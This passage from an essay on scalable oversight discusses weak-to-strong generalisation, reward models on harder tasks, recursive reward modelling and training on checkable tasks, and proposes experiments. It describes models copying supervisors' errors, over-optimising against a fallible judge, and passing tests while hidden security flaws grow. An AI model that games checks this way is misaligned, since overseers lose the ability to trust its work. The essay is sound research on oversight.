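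Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy with human supervisors. The student had learned from text by people who could do these tasks, so the skills may have been easier to draw out than abilities no person has. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and could learn to copy those mistakes. With unlimited training data, a student trained only to fit the labels should copy its supervisor exactly and do no better.

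Researchers could test imitation as an oversight strategy by repeating the earlier experiment, in which the same people write and judge, with experts working on problems slightly beyond their ability. The correct answers would have to be known from another source. Researchers would train one policy on its own samples to match the experts' demonstrations, and another by RLHF on the experts' judgements. If the two did about equally well, developers could avoid most of the risk of optimising against a fallible judge by using imitation. If only the RLHF policy surpassed the experts, the judgements would have contributed something that imitation can't replace.

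If negative examples explain much of RLHF's advantage, people might be able to improve a model beyond their own level by ranking ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that preference labels on human-level answers might help train superhuman models, but leave the idea to future work. Their experiments never went beyond what people can check. Somebody also has to notice when a model has gone too far, as with the policy that learned to put a heading on nearly every word. A test would train only on comparisons between weak answers, continue well past the level of those answers, and measure whether true quality starts to fall before judges can detect the decline.

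### Reward models on harder tasks

If reward models are easier to train than policies, people might need to judge only work they can evaluate, and the reward model could score work that is too hard for them. Sun and colleagues' results on competition mathematics support this, but only for hard problems that resembled the easy ones used in training.

Burns and colleagues' result on reward models is less encouraging. They had small models supervise larger ones on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often began to copy the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Chess results fell in between, with students recovering more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as strong, but almost nothing when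 it was much weaker. Supervising in steps, through models of intermediate size, helped in chess but not with reward models.

Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. But their experiment doesn't refute the idea that reward models are easier to train, because they didn't train a policy directly on the same weak labels. The policy might have recovered even less. They also left out the reinforcement learning step, so the results don't show how much a policy would gain from such a reward model or how soon it would over-optimise.

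A suitable test would compare a reward model, a policy trained offline on the same comparisons, and a policy trained online against the reward model. The training comparisons would cover only problems that labellers can judge reliably, while the test problems would get steadily harder. If the reward model's lead over the offline policy held steady as difficulty increased, developers could rely on reward models for harder work. If the lead disappeared at the point where labellers can no longer judge the problems themselves, RLHF would be limited to problems that its labellers can judge.

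In 2022, Leike opposed relying on this kind of generalisation, although he later co-wrote the paper with Burns. He argued that without evaluating what a system does, developers are "flying blind" and may not learn that generalisation has failed until it is too late. His alternative is recursive reward modelling, in which people use models trained with feedback to help evaluate harder work, and repeat the process. Wang and colleagues updated a reward model on the policy's own answers, without collecting new labels. Their method still has the problem Leike described, because the reward model's scores can't reveal a fault that it doesn't recognise.

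### Tasks with checkable results

Developers can avoid weak judges by choosing tasks that a program or a simple test can check. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include Sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but little time to test. Leike's example is a model that proves theorems, since a proof checker accepts only correct proofs, however clever the model is.

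Training on checkable tasks has the best record of these strategies, since reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding in many of the experiments covered earlier. But the checks often miss part of what people want. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of receiving a large piece of code from a contractor. Tests can show that the code works, but formally specifying everything it should do, including having no security holes, could take as much work as writing it. Leike discusses a model that can predict how a drug will act but can't explain why. Clinical trials would check most of its predictions but could miss side effects that take many years to appear.

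Training on checkable tasks helps more if good behaviour carries over to the parts that nobody checks. Researchers could test this by training a policy with RL to write programs that pass tests, then having security experts look for holes the tests don't cover. They would compare the results with those for the model before training and for a policy trained by SFT on the same problems. If security holes became more common as test scores rose, the correlation r between visible and hidden quality would be negative, and more training on the checkable part would make the unchecked part worse.
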